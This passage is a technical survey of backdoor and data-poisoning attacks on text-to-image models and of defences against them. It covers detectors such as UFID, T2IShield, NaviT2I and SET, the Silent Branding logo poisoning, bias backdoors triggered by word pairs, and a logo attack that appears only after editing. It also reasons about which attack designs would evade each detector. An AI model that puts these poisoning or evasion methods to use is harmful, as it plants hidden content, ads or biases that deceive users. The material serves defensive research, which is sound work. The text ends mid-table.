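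Style changes are probably the easiest to overlook. A prompt for "a bus in the rain" doesn't mention a style, so a watercolour of that scene still matches the prompt. A user who dislikes it may just try again. The change would be exposed if the prompt asked for a photograph, and might be if a user kept getting watercolours without requesting them. These are judgements about likely reactions, because the papers report measurements from classifiers and CLIP, not what viewers noticed.

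Changes that a user is most likely to excuse are often of little use to an attacker. Turning motorbikes into bicycles, for example, doesn't advertise a product or shock anyone. Changes to people's attributes may be an exception. A prompt for "a man at a desk" doesn't specify his age, dress or skin colour, so a user could mistake a bias in any of them for the model's normal behaviour.

A small replacement can also do harm when nobody looks at the pictures. Wang and colleagues describe a developer who generates extra pictures of stop signs and, without checking them, uses them to train a system that recognises traffic signs. If the generator draws speed limit signs instead, the system learns to call them stop signs. The attack depends on the prompt, because the developer uses it to label the pictures. A picture that contained both signs would teach the system a less clear-cut mistake.

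## Detectors that look for sameness (2024 to 2026)

A service that generates thousands of pictures an hour has nobody checking them, so its operator needs a program to reject triggered prompts. The first such programs for text-to-image models appeared in 2024, when many known attacks still replaced the whole picture. These programs detected the sameness that such attacks produce in the finished pictures or in the network's attention, and did not compare the picture with the prompt.

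### Similar pictures from different prompts

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a defender who sees only prompts and pictures, such as a company that rents a model through an online service. The detector appends unrelated phrases to a prompt, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", and generates a picture from each version. In a clean model, each phrase changes the picture. If the prompt contains a trigger for a fixed-image attack or an override, every version contains it too, and all the pictures show the target.

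An image encoder such as CLIP then turns each picture into a vector, and the detector computes the cosine similarity s of every pair. For n pictures the score is

D = Σ_{i<j} s_ij / (n(n − 1))

The paper calls this score "graph density" because it treats the pictures as points in a network and the similarities as the strengths of the links. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so D is half the average similarity. The factor of one half doesn't affect detection as long as the threshold uses the same scale. The defender chooses the threshold using a small set of validation prompts and rejects any prompt that scores above it.

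The prompt "a dog on a sofa" and three versions of it with added phrases give four pictures, which form six pairs. The similarities in this table are invented.

| Pair | Clean prompt | Fixed-image attack | Object replacement (dog to cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
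| 3 and 4 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Sum | 3.42 | 5.92 | 3.44 |
| D (sum divided by 12) | 0.285 | 0.493 | 0.287 |

A threshold of 0.40 catches the fixed-image attack easily. No threshold separates the replacement from the clean prompt in practice, because four images of cats in different settings are about as similar to one another as four images of dogs in different settings. Lowering the threshold to 0.286 would catch this one replacement, but it would also reject a large share of ordinary prompts.

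The paper measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. For models that don't take prompts, the detector adds a little noise to the starting noise instead of adding a phrase to the prompt, and the AUROC averaged at least 99%. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, it averaged 89% on captions for celebrity faces and 89% on captions for Pokémon pictures. On the faces, it was lower for attacks that changed less of the picture the user requested: 96% for *VillanDiffusion*, 90% for the override from *Rickrolling the Artist*, 87% for that paper's attribute attack and 82% for the personalization attack.

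Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited when triggered pictures are as varied as clean ones, and they give BadT2I as an example. They also prove that triggered pictures stay more alike after a small change to the input, but they assume that triggered pictures vary less than clean ones by a certain margin, so the proof doesn't apply to attacks like BadT2I.

The detector was tested against an attacker who knows about it and tries to evade it by mixing clean pictures into TrojDiff's target set, so that the trigger no longer always produces Mickey Mouse. Detection got worse as the share of clean pictures rose, but the triggered pictures also stopped resembling the target. The test covers only an attacker who gains variety by weakening the attack, so it doesn't cover BadT2I, which gets its variety from the user's prompt without weakening the attack.

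### Attention maps that become alike

A defender who has the model's weights can inspect its internals while it generates an image. *T2IShield* (2024), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind EvilEdit), examined the cross-attention maps of triggered prompts. In a clean model, each word's map has its own shape. In models backdoored with the *Rickrolling the Artist* override or with *VillanDiffusion*, the trigger made the other words' maps more like its own. The paper calls this the "Assimilation Phenomenon" and explains that a trigger must suppress the other words to produce its own content.

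The simpler of the paper's two tests measures how far the maps lie from their average:

F = (1/L) · Σᵢ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

L is the number of tokens, M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the map of token i averaged over all denoising steps, and M̄ is the average of all the maps. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between cells. A low F means the maps are alike, and the detector flags any prompt whose F is below a threshold. The finer test compresses each map to 20 numbers and computes how these numbers vary together across the tokens. A linear classifier trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts then decides whether the prompt contains a trigger.

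The team evaluated both tests on another 3,000 prompts of each kind, with triggers and targets that were new to the classifier. The simple test had an average F1 score of 86.5%, and the finer one 88.9%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that really contain a trigger) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags). *VillanDiffusion* was harder to detect, because its triggers change the shape of the other words' maps but leave differences in their strength. The simple test flagged 95.8% of *VillanDiffusion*'s triggered prompts, but about a third of the prompts it flagged were clean. That share would be much larger in a real service, where triggered prompts would be rare.

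The finer test also works less well on attacks it wasn't trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it only on triggers from *Rickrolling the Artist*, its F1 score was 93.0% on that attack and 79.0% on *VillanDiffusion*. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't choose training examples to match it.

T2IShield also locates the trigger. It splits a suspicious prompt in half, generates a picture from each half, and keeps a half whose picture resembles the original. It repeats this until a single token remains. If neither half gives a similar picture, it treats the alarm as false. The F1 score for this step was 86.4%. Once the trigger is known, the defender edits the text encoder so that the trigger acts like an empty prompt. This edit lowered the attack success rate from 97% to 1%.

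This search also relies on sameness. With an override trigger, the half of the prompt that contains the trigger still produces the full target. But if the trigger only turns a dog into a cat and the prompt is "a dog on a sofa in a sunny room", the half with the trigger might give a cat without the room. Its similarity to the original image could then fall below the threshold, and T2IShield would dismiss a correct alarm. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that replace the whole picture.

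### Removing one word at a time

In 2025, *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* tested both detectors on a wider range of attacks and proposed another detector, NaviT2I. The paper argues that the older methods assume "Trigger Dominance", that the trigger decides the output regardless of the rest of the prompt. That assumption fails when the attack changes only an object, a style or a patch, because the other words still affect the picture.

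NaviT2I hides each meaningful token of the prompt in turn behind a blank one. It runs a single denoising step each time and measures how much the activity in the network's layers changes. For token k it computes

V_k = δ(c, c_k) / ‖T(c) − T(c_k)‖

where c is the full prompt, c_k the prompt without token k, δ the change in neuron activity, and T the text encoder. The division corrects for the fact that some words change the prompt's meaning more than others. The prompt's score is the largest V_k divided by the average of the others, after leaving out the top quarter. A high score means that one token affects the network far more than the rest.

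The detector can stop after one step because the prompt has most of its influence early. The researchers gave backdoored models a triggered prompt for part of a 50-step run and a clean prompt for the rest. The final picture matched whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt was used for fewer steps.

The defender needs only clean prompts to set the threshold. In the paper, the defender fits a normal distribution to their scores and flags any prompt that scores more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average. If the clean scores followed that distribution, the detector would wrongly flag about one clean prompt in nine.

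The main experiment used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 1,000 captions for each attack, half of them containing a trigger. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. T2IShield's results are from the finer of its two tests.

| Attack | What changes in the picture | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VillanDiffusion*, two-token trigger | everything | 99.9 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| *VillanDiffusion*, one-token trigger | everything | 95.7 | 92.6 | 98.9 |
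| *Rickrolling the Artist*, override | everything | 72.9 | 94.1 | 99.9 |
| *Rickrolling the Artist*, attribute | style | 69.1 | 80.2 | 99.8 |
| Personalization | one object | 64.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | corner patch | 62.4 | 70.7 | 89.7 |
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | corner patch | 47.6 | 62.1 | 97.0 |
| EvilEdit | one object | 42.7 | 57.8 | 85.5 |
| Average | | 69.3 | 78.0 | 96.3 |

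UFID and T2IShield do best on attacks that replace the whole picture and perform close to chance on several of the others. NaviT2I does much better on those, though it does worst on EvilEdit, which changes one object. With the threshold fixed in advance, it classified only 71.7% of the EvilEdit prompts correctly.

NaviT2I is also the fastest of these detectors. On the same graphics card, it took 1.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.5 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID, which has to generate four complete pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer for denoising, NaviT2I had an AUROC of 99.9% for the override and 82.8% for the attribute attack. UFID was close to guessing on both, and T2IShield could not run because it needs the attention maps of the older U-Net.

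### Obvious to a person, invisible to a program

A model backdoored with EvilEdit can draw a zebra when the user asks for a cat. The user sees the error immediately, but UFID detected EvilEdit no better than chance because it compares the pictures only with each other.

Detectors can also catch attacks that a viewer might overlook. A model without prompts that has learned from small photographs of animals and vehicles should sometimes draw a horse, so a viewer has no reason to be suspicious when TrojDiff makes it draw one. UFID detected this kind of attack with an AUROC of 98%, because slightly different starting noise kept producing the same class of picture. A user may not mind an unrequested watercolour style either, but NaviT2I almost perfectly detected the attribute attack, which changes the style.

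Whether one of these detectors catches an attack therefore does not show whether the picture looks wrong. Checking the picture against the prompt, as BlackMirror does, comes closer to measuring what a user would notice.

### Scaling the attention

In April 2026, *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* proposed a detector named SET, which disturbs the attention instead of the prompt. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

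softmax(λ · QKᵀ/√d) · V

A λ above 1 concentrates the attention of each region of the picture on the words it already weighted most, while a λ below 1 spreads it more evenly. SET applies several factors of both kinds during the first five denoising steps and records how far the layer's output moves from its normal value. A small network learns the normal range of responses from 1,000 clean prompts, and SET flags a prompt whose responses fall outside it.

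The paper explains the effect with a region that attends to just two tokens. Let a and b be their scores, p₁ and p₂ their shares of the attention, and v₁ and v₂ their values. Near λ = 1, the output changes at the rate

p₁ · p₂ · (a − b) · (v₁ − v₂)

If one token already has nearly all the attention, p₁ · p₂ is close to zero and scaling barely changes the output. The output changes more if the tokens share the attention but have different scores and values. A backdoor can alter any of these quantities, and the direction of the difference depends on the attack. SET therefore learns only what is normal and flags large departures in any direction.

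This derivation doesn't guarantee that the detector works. The paper's theorem assumes that clean and triggered prompts respond at different average rates, and applies only to factors close to 1. SET uses factors from 0.2 to 20, so the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

The researchers tested SET against five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 1,000 prompts per attack, half of which contained the trigger. SET's AUROC averaged 95.1%, compared with 86.0% for the best older detector. Its AUROC was at least 99.6% for *Rickrolling the Artist*, *VillanDiffusion* and BadT2I. For EvilEdit it was 83.4%, and SET classified only 65.1% of those prompts correctly.

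SET is also very sensitive to its settings. Reducing the number of clean training prompts from 1,000 to 800 lowered the average AUROC from 95.1% to 61.8%, and increasing the number to 1,200 lowered the AUROC to 44.5%, which is worse than guessing. A few more normal examples shouldn't make a sound method fail. The published settings may simply suit these five attacks, and a defender who has no triggered prompts would have no way to find the right settings for a new attack.

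The retests of older detectors also disagree. For BadT2I, *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* gives T2IShield's finer test an AUROC of 99.8%, whereas the NaviT2I paper found 62.1% or 70.7%, depending on the trigger. UFID scored 28.7% for BadT2I and 37.4% for *Rickrolling the Artist* in the newer tests, so triggered prompts tended to give more varied pictures than clean ones. NaviT2I's score for EvilEdit fell from 85.5% in its own paper to 70.8%, possibly because the NaviT2I team kept only the EvilEdit prompts on which the backdoor had worked. Both papers find that UFID and T2IShield fail on EvilEdit, so the evidence for a weakness is stronger there than for BadT2I.

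T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I also do worse against some attacks published in 2025 and 2026, according to *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* and *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

### Which traces should survive when the request is kept

None of these detector papers tests an attack designed to keep the requested object and add another, so what follows is inference from how the methods work.

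Similarity between pictures should be a weak sign of a backdoor that keeps the requested content. Suppose a trigger adds a banana to whatever the user requests. UFID's four versions of "a dog on a sofa" would all contain a banana, which might make them slightly more similar. But the versions of a clean prompt also share a dog and a sofa, and the phrases UFID adds would change the rest of the picture in both cases. The results for patches and single objects suggest that one shared element isn't enough for detection.

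Similarity between attention maps should also weaken, because the word "dog" needs its own region for the model to draw the dog properly. The trigger therefore can't take over every map, and an attack that keeps the requested content has to avoid much of what T2IShield measures. It might still leave some words' maps abnormal, but averaging over a long prompt would dilute the effect.

NaviT2I's signal is more likely to survive. Hiding the trigger would remove the banana from the picture, so the trigger must still affect the network. But hiding "dog" in a clean prompt also removes an object, so the trigger would stand out only if its effect were unusually large relative to how much it changes the text vectors. A meaningless token that adds a whole object might have such an effect, especially if the backdoor is in the denoising network and the encoder is clean.

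The outcome for SET is harder to predict. A large λ favours whichever token has the highest score, so scaling could upset the balance between the dog and the banana. But it could do the same with a clean prompt that asks for both. The detector would have to distinguish a hidden second object from one that the user requested, and the experiments on single-object replacement don't show whether it can.

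### Rewording every prompt

A defender can also try to disable the trigger without checking whether a prompt contains one. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) slightly alter each prompt before passing it to the text encoder. They first replace look-alike foreign letters with ordinary Latin ones. They then swap some words for synonyms or translate them into another language, so that "white cat" may become "white gato". Finally, they add spelling errors by deleting, inserting or swapping characters.

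They tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with two triggers for each of three attacks, and used CLIP to judge whether an image showed the target. They computed FID on images generated from 3,000 clean captions.

| Attack | ASR without rewording | ASR with rewording | FID without | FID with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 41.36, 41.36 | 31.25, 31.25 |
| *VillanDiffusion* | 99%, 100% | 28%, 30% | 28.92, 38.67 | 22.73, 26.12 |
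| Textual Inversion (personalization) | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 37.97, 41.85 | 31.13, 31.07 |

Chew and colleagues explain that the personalization attack moves the text vector for "beautiful car" close to that of the Chow Chow, while related phrases such as "beautiful automobile" stay near their old meaning. A synonym or a spelling error therefore keeps the prompt from activating the backdoor. *VillanDiffusion* leaves the encoder unchanged, and they attribute its failure on reworded triggers to the trigger no longer taking over the cross-attention. They also found no assimilation in the personalization attack, which is consistent with T2IShield's poor performance against that attack in the later NaviT2I tests.

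The FID improved in every case, which the paper takes as a sign that the damage rewording does to the prompt's meaning is acceptable. But FID doesn't measure whether pictures match their prompts, so a set of realistic faces could score well even if the hair colours were wrong. A CLIP score between each picture and the user's original wording would have been a better test. The word filter in the BadT2I paper made clean pictures clearly worse, so this result is still more encouraging.

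Rewording acts on the trigger regardless of what the picture shows, so it should work about equally well whether the attacker's object replaces the requested one or appears beside it. However, the tests don't include an attack that adds an object beside the requested one. A trigger that tolerates synonyms and spelling errors would still work. The method also alters every user's prompts, even when their model has no backdoor.

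## Logos and biases added to otherwise correct pictures (2024 to 2026)

A picture can match its prompt and still contain something the user didn't ask for. From 2024 onwards, several teams designed attacks that rely on this by adding brand logos or changing details the prompt had left open. They explicitly aimed to keep everything the user had requested.

### A logo that needs no trigger

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) began by further training SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models, on pictures of the same toy in many places and styles. The captions did not describe the toy. When the team then asked for a cosy campfire scene, the model drew the toy as well, and it did so consistently for similar plain prompts.

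The toy appears in every training picture, but no caption mentions it, so the network learns to draw it whatever the caption says while still following the caption for the rest of the scene. BadT2I's patch attack works similarly, except that it needs a trigger.

A toy beside a campfire is an object added to the requested scene, much like the output of a coexistence attack. The team then switched to logos, because a logo is easier to hide than a whole subject.

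In the full attack, the attacker adds a logo to a collection of pictures and shares it on a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where other people download it to train their own models. The attack has to meet three conditions:

- the trained model's pictures contain the logo
- the changes to the training pictures are hard to notice
- the model does its intended job as well as one trained on the original pictures.

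Because the logo appears without a trigger, this is strictly speaking data poisoning (tampering with training data) and not a backdoor.

A program inserts the logos. It makes small edits to a picture to find where the logo would naturally appear, repaints that place in the picture's style, and checks that a detector can still recognise the logo. It leaves the captions unchanged.

The team tested the attack on a varied collection of pictures from Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and on a set of tarot cards in a single style. They then generated 100 pictures from varied prompts and counted how many contained the logo. The table gives averages over eight invented logos.

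| Share of training pictures with the logo | Logo in generated pictures, Midjourney set | Logo in generated pictures, tarot set |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| Half | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| All | 45.0% | 39.7% |

Even when every training picture had the logo, more than half of the generated pictures did not. An attacker who wants to advertise may not mind, since users would still see the logo often. The logo appeared much more often when the team tied it to one category of object, which makes the attack a backdoor triggered by an everyday word. With a quarter of the Midjourney pictures altered, the model drew the logo in 78.5% of the test pictures.

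Training on the altered pictures hardly affected how well the model did its intended job. On the Midjourney set, the CLIP score was 0.313, compared with 0.314 for a model trained on the originals. On the tarot set, a measure of how well the model had learned the style fell from 0.880 to 0.872.

The logo could also spread from one model to another. The team trained new models on pictures generated by models that had already learned a logo. In four trials, the share of pictures with the logo fell between the first model and the second from 51% to 43%, 48% to 41%, 43% to 35% and 18% to 7%. The MultiAttack paper warns of this kind of spread, and these trials measured it, though for a logo rather than a whole object.

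### What people noticed

Jang and colleagues also asked people to judge the altered training pictures. Participants looked at 25 pictures containing the same logo and 25 originals. They decided whether each was suitable for training, answered questions about things like image quality, and could mark a picture as manipulated. For comparison, the team made a cruder set by pasting logos of similar size in random places.

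People easily spotted the pasted logos, but they rejected only 0.5% to 1.5% of the pictures with blended logos, and their rejection rate for the originals was in the same range. OpenAI's GPT-4o model, applying the same criteria, rejected about 6% of the pictures with blended logos, close to its false-alarm rate on the originals.

This is good evidence that the tampering is hard to notice in the training data, but weaker evidence that it is hard to notice in generated pictures, because the participants were not looking at pictures from the poisoned model. The program had edited each training picture separately and retried whenever its detector couldn't find the logo. Nothing checks a generated picture in this way before the user sees it.

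The team also showed people generated pictures in which its detector had already found the logo. It showed them what the logo looked like and asked whether it was there. People could see it, which supports the detector's counts but also means that the logo is visible to anyone who knows what to look for. Neither test asked people to compare a generated picture with its prompt and say whether anything seemed wrong.

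The rejection rates may have been low because participants missed the logos, or because they saw them and didn't mind, since bags, mugs and shirts in ordinary pictures often have logos. Half of the 50 pictures contained the same logo, so participants could have noticed the repetition, but they were asked to judge each picture separately. GPT-4o could pick out the repeated pattern when the researchers gave it several pictures together and asked about the whole set. They mention this as a possible defence but did not develop it, because processing many pictures at once takes a lot of computing power.

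The comparison with pasted logos also shows that a small change in CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, doesn't establish that an addition is hard to see. On the Midjourney set, pasting a logo changed the score by an average of 0.015, and blending it in changed the score by 0.008. On the tarot cards, the changes were 0.010 and 0.008. People easily told the two methods apart despite these small differences in score.

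### Details the prompt leaves open

In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor that influences details a prompt leaves open, such as a doctor's age or skin colour. Its trigger is two ordinary words used together, typically a noun with a verb or an adjective. Users can type both words unaided, so the attacker doesn't need to get a strange token into their prompts.

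The attacker trains the model on pictures that show the bias, with captions that contain both trigger words but don't mention the bias. Other training pictures don't show the bias and have captions with only one of the words, so that the model learns to add the bias only when a prompt contains both.

The team tested six biases with 300 varied prompts each and generated 20 pictures per prompt. A separate model, LLaVA, judged whether each picture showed the bias. The results below are for prompts that contained both words. The CLIP scores are on a different scale from those in *Silent Branding Attack*.

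| Bias | Clean model | Backdoored model | CLIP score, clean | CLIP score, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald president in a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Old Chinese person | 43.9% | 68.8% | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Female professor | 8.6% | 68.5% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Yellow wall behind a president | 13.5% | 50.2% | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% | 20.2 | 20.1 |
| Einstein in a top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 19.9 | 19.9 |

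The pictures matched their prompts about as well as the clean model's did. According to the paper's abstract, the biases became four to eight times as common, but the old Chinese person became only about 1.6 times as common, because the clean model already drew an old person in 44% of cases.

Naseh and colleagues argue that users overlook the rest of a picture as long as it shows everything they asked for, so they use the CLIP score to measure how hard the attack is to detect. They don't test this claim on users, and people noticed the pasted logos even though the CLIP score hardly moved, which is evidence against it. They had people look at 500 pictures only to check LLaVA's judgements. People and LLaVA agreed on 97.6% of the pictures for the racial bias and 90.4% for the top hat.

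Some biases would probably raise more suspicion than others. A dark-skinned doctor satisfies a request for a doctor, and a single picture gives no reason for suspicion. Einstein in a top hat at his writing desk is odd, though a user might assume the model added the hat by chance. Of the six cases, only the hat clearly involves adding an object, and it had the lowest rate, but one case is too few to tell whether objects are harder to add than attributes.

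The paper points out that users are more likely to notice a bias when nearly every picture shows it. The attacker therefore wants the bias to appear much more often than it does with the clean model, but less than 100% of the time. For the earlier attacks, a higher success rate was better.

The bias also appeared when a prompt contained only one of the two words. Averaged over the two words, the share of female professors rose from 15.3% in the clean model to 48.8%, and the share of dark-skinned doctors rose from 13.2% to 32.6%. Someone testing the model could therefore find a hint of these biases without guessing both words.

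A backdoor can also use a brand to fill in a detail the prompt leaves open. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes backdoors that shift pictures of burgers, coffee and drinks towards McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola. Coffee needs some kind of cup, so a Starbucks cup satisfies the request as well as any other. The researchers built these backdoored models to test their measures of bias.

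### A brand that appears only after editing

People often generate a picture with one model and then edit it with another. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack on the second step. The first picture contains a logo so faint that the user is unlikely to see it. When the user asks the editing model to add a related object, the model draws the logo clearly on that object. In one example, the user generates a picture of a dog and then asks an editing model to make the dog drive a car. The car comes out as a Mercedes, although neither prompt mentions a brand.

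The attacker can run a website that generates pictures and adds the faint logo to each one, or distribute a model trained to add it. The editing model is an ordinary commercial model that the attacker does not modify. The team tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with six logos, using 100 pairs of prompts for each.

With the website, the logo appeared in 52.3% of the pictures edited by Gemini and 36.5% of those edited by GPT Image. Without the attack, the average was 2.7%. With the downloaded model, the rates were 44.2% for Gemini and 43.2% for GPT Image. In 31.2% and 33.2% of cases, respectively, the logo appeared after editing and the original mark was also too faint to see. The downloaded model's rates cover only pictures in which it had embedded the mark, so the share of all its pictures would be lower.

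The researchers had also chosen edits that suited each logo. When they hid the Mercedes logo and asked Gemini to add a car, the logo appeared 45% of the time, but when they asked for a bag, it appeared only 4% of the time. The results look more natural because the logo tends to appear on related objects, as a car maker's badge would on a car. But this also means a typical user's edits would trigger the attack much less often than the main results suggest.

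To judge whether the first picture looked normal, the team used a formula that estimates the smallest change an average person can see. By this estimate, all six logos were invisible at the two faintest settings and visible from the fourth setting upwards. Stronger marks worked better, so the attacker has to trade success against visibility. The study had no human participants to check these estimates.

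The formula also accounts only for the mark, not the rest of the picture. Editing models rarely pick up the mark against a busy background, so the attack steers the first model towards small subjects and large empty areas. That may look fine for a portrait of a dog, but someone who asks for a crowded market might wonder why most of the picture is blank. Sun and colleagues report that the CLIP score fell only slightly, but that score is a poor measure of such changes in composition.

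The brand is meant to be visible after editing, but the attack hides where it came from. A user who notices the Mercedes badge will probably blame the editing model, which added the car, and has no obvious reason to check the first picture.

The team's countermeasure repaints smooth backgrounds before the picture reaches the editor. The team reports that this succeeded in 87.4% of cases for the website and 92.3% for the downloaded model, counting a picture as a success if it had no visible logo afterwards. Roughly half of the unprotected pictures would also have passed that test, so the countermeasure helps, but less than the percentages suggest.

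### What makes an addition easy to overlook

Making the added content small helps hide it but isn't enough. BadT2I's patch covered a sixteenth of the picture and was still obvious. In *Silent Branding Attack*, people easily spotted the pasted logos, which were about as large as the blended ones. The two sets differed mainly in where the logo went and how well it matched the picture's style, so this comparison is the clearest evidence that placement and style matter.

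A visible logo also needs a plausible surface. Jang and colleagues found that on smooth, single-coloured areas such as snowfields, logos were too noticeable or their program failed to insert them. They left the strip of text at the bottom of the tarot cards alone because any change there would have been obvious. The editing attack, however, works best on smooth backgrounds, because they help the editing model find a logo that people can't see.

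The two attacks therefore rely on different kinds of stealth. Silent Branding produces logos that anyone can see and relies on nobody finding them strange. Sun and colleagues retested it as a way to embed faint logos and found that it rarely worked and that every logo it did embed was visible. This isn't much of a criticism, because Silent Branding doesn't try to make its logos faint.

Choosing a detail that the prompt leaves open may be the hardest kind of change to notice in a single picture, because it doesn't contradict the prompt and the lighting and placement can look normal. However, the attacker can only use details that the user hasn't specified, so a more detailed prompt leaves fewer to choose from.

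These changes are easier to find over many pictures, especially when the attack has no trigger. If a share p of a model's pictures contains a logo, the chance that at least two of n pictures contain it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

assuming that the pictures are independent. At the 45% rate in the first table, ten pictures from ordinary prompts give a 98% chance of a repeated logo. At 10.5%, it takes about 50 pictures to reach 97%. The tester still has to notice the repetition, which is easier with a famous brand than with an unfamiliar symbol. For the biases with two-word triggers, random sampling helps much less. On prompts without either word, the backdoored models showed the biases almost exactly as often as the clean ones, so a tester would have to try likely words and compare the results with a clean model.

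When a backdoor adds a logo to an existing surface or changes a detail the prompt leaves unspecified, the model still draws only the requested object, such as a bag with a logo or a doctor with a different appearance. An attack that puts a banana next to a requested dog adds a second object, and image models often fail to draw two objects even when the prompt names both.

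## Why image models struggle to draw two objects (2023 to 2026)

In *Attend-and-Excite*, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) asked an unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 for a yellow bowl and a blue cat, and it drew only the bowl. In other cases the model blends the two objects, so a mouse next to a cat comes out looking like a cat. In *Separate-and-Enhance*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the same model on 276 prompts that each named two objects, and a detector found both in only 21% of the pictures.

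### How an object goes missing

Each region of a picture must divide its attention among the words of the prompt, but Chefer and colleagues point out that no region has to give much of it to any particular word, such as "cat". If none does, the picture won't contain a cat.

The attention maps of two words can also overlap. *A-STAR* (2023) and Bao and colleagues both found that this often happened when an object was missing. For "a bottle and a bowl on a table", the attention for "bottle" fell on the bowl, and no bottle appeared. A region that attends to both words gets a mixture of the two objects or, if it attends much more to one word, mostly that word's object. In the picture with the cat-like mouse, "cat" had more attention than "mouse" where the mouse should have been.

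The same prompt can succeed from one random start and fail from another, and success also depends on which objects the prompt names. *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2024) checked images with an automated judge that answers questions about them. Stable Diffusion v1.4 drew both objects for 40.0% of prompts that named two, and all three for 15.2% of prompts that named three. Stable Diffusion 2 drew every requested object for 71.3% of the prompts in a benchmark of mostly common pairings, but for only 23.2% in one that also includes rare pairings. The two benchmarks may also differ in other ways.

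### Correcting a picture while the model draws it

Attend-and-Excite leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the unfinished picture. At each step it looks at the cross-attention map of every object word and computes

L = max_s (1 − max A_s)

where A_s is the map for word s. The inner maximum finds the region where that word is strongest, and the outer one picks the word whose strongest region is weakest. The method then changes the latent grid z slightly in the direction that lowers L:

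z′ = z − α · ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the grid, and α sets the size of the adjustment. If "cat" is the neglected word, the adjustment makes some region attend to it more. The denoising network then continues from the adjusted grid.

The method smooths each map first, so that a single strong cell isn't enough. In one test without smoothing, "crown" had very high attention in a tiny area on a rabbit's head, but the model didn't draw a full crown. At three points, the method also repeats the adjustment until every object word reaches a minimum strength, which rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and then 0.8.

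These adjustments happen only in the first 25 of 50 steps, because the early steps settle where objects go. Chefer and colleagues found that later adjustments only added visual flaws. Simply multiplying a missing object's attention doesn't help much, because the object has no region of its own yet and the multiplication strengthens it in the wrong place.

Chefer and colleagues tested Attend-and-Excite on 276 prompts that paired 12 animals and 12 objects, with 64 pictures for each prompt. Bao and colleagues later reused these prompts. Because a CLIP score for the whole prompt can hide a missing object, Chefer and colleagues scored each object separately and kept the lower score. Attend-and-Excite beat plain Stable Diffusion by at least 7% on this measure. They also asked 65 people which of four methods' pictures best matched a prompt. Attend-and-Excite received 91% of the votes for pairs of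 animals and about 77% for the other pairs.

On one type of graphics card, the correction increased the time needed to make a picture from 5.6 seconds to 9.7, or to 15.4 if the prompt was difficult. Unusual combinations, such as an elephant with a sombrero, also tended to look less realistic.

The votes don't measure how often both objects were complete. Marioriyad and colleagues had people rate each requested object as complete, partial or missing. The share of complete objects rose only from 54.7% with plain Stable Diffusion to 57.9% with Attend-and-Excite. Counting each partial object as half gives a much larger increase, from 57.5% to 69.6%. This implies that partial objects rose from about 6% to 23%, so the method mostly turned missing objects into incomplete ones. When an automated judge did the scoring, the share of pictures with both objects rose far more, from 40.0% to 76.5%. A success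 rate measured only by a program can therefore count many badly drawn objects as successes.

### How the overlap measure works

Bao and colleagues trained the model to keep objects apart, so that it would need no correction during generation. They used two loss terms, one that penalizes overlap between the objects' attention maps and one that strengthens each object's map.

If a region gives attention O to one word and P to the other, their overlap there is

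OP / (O + P)

If two words each receive 0.4 attention in a region, the product of their attention values divided by the sum is 0.16/0.8 = 0.20. If one receives 0.8 and the other 0.05, the result is 0.04/0.85, or about 0.05. The total attention is about the same in both cases, but in the second, nearly all of it goes to one word.

The result is always between half the smaller share and the full smaller share, so it can be low only if at least one word has little attention in that region. The first loss term is the highest overlap anywhere in the picture. Training can reduce it only by lowering at least one word's attention in each region they share. If both words still have strong attention somewhere, it must be in different places, and the model can draw two objects.

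Low overlap alone doesn't guarantee this. The invented example below uses a strip of four neighbouring regions and the prompt "a cat and a frog". The spread is the variance of a word's position along the strip, Σ pᵢ(i − μ)², where pᵢ is the fraction of the word's attention on region i and μ is the word's average position.

| Arrangement | Attention to "cat" | Attention to "frog" | Highest overlap | Spread of "cat" | Spread of "frog" |
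|---|---|---|---|---|---|
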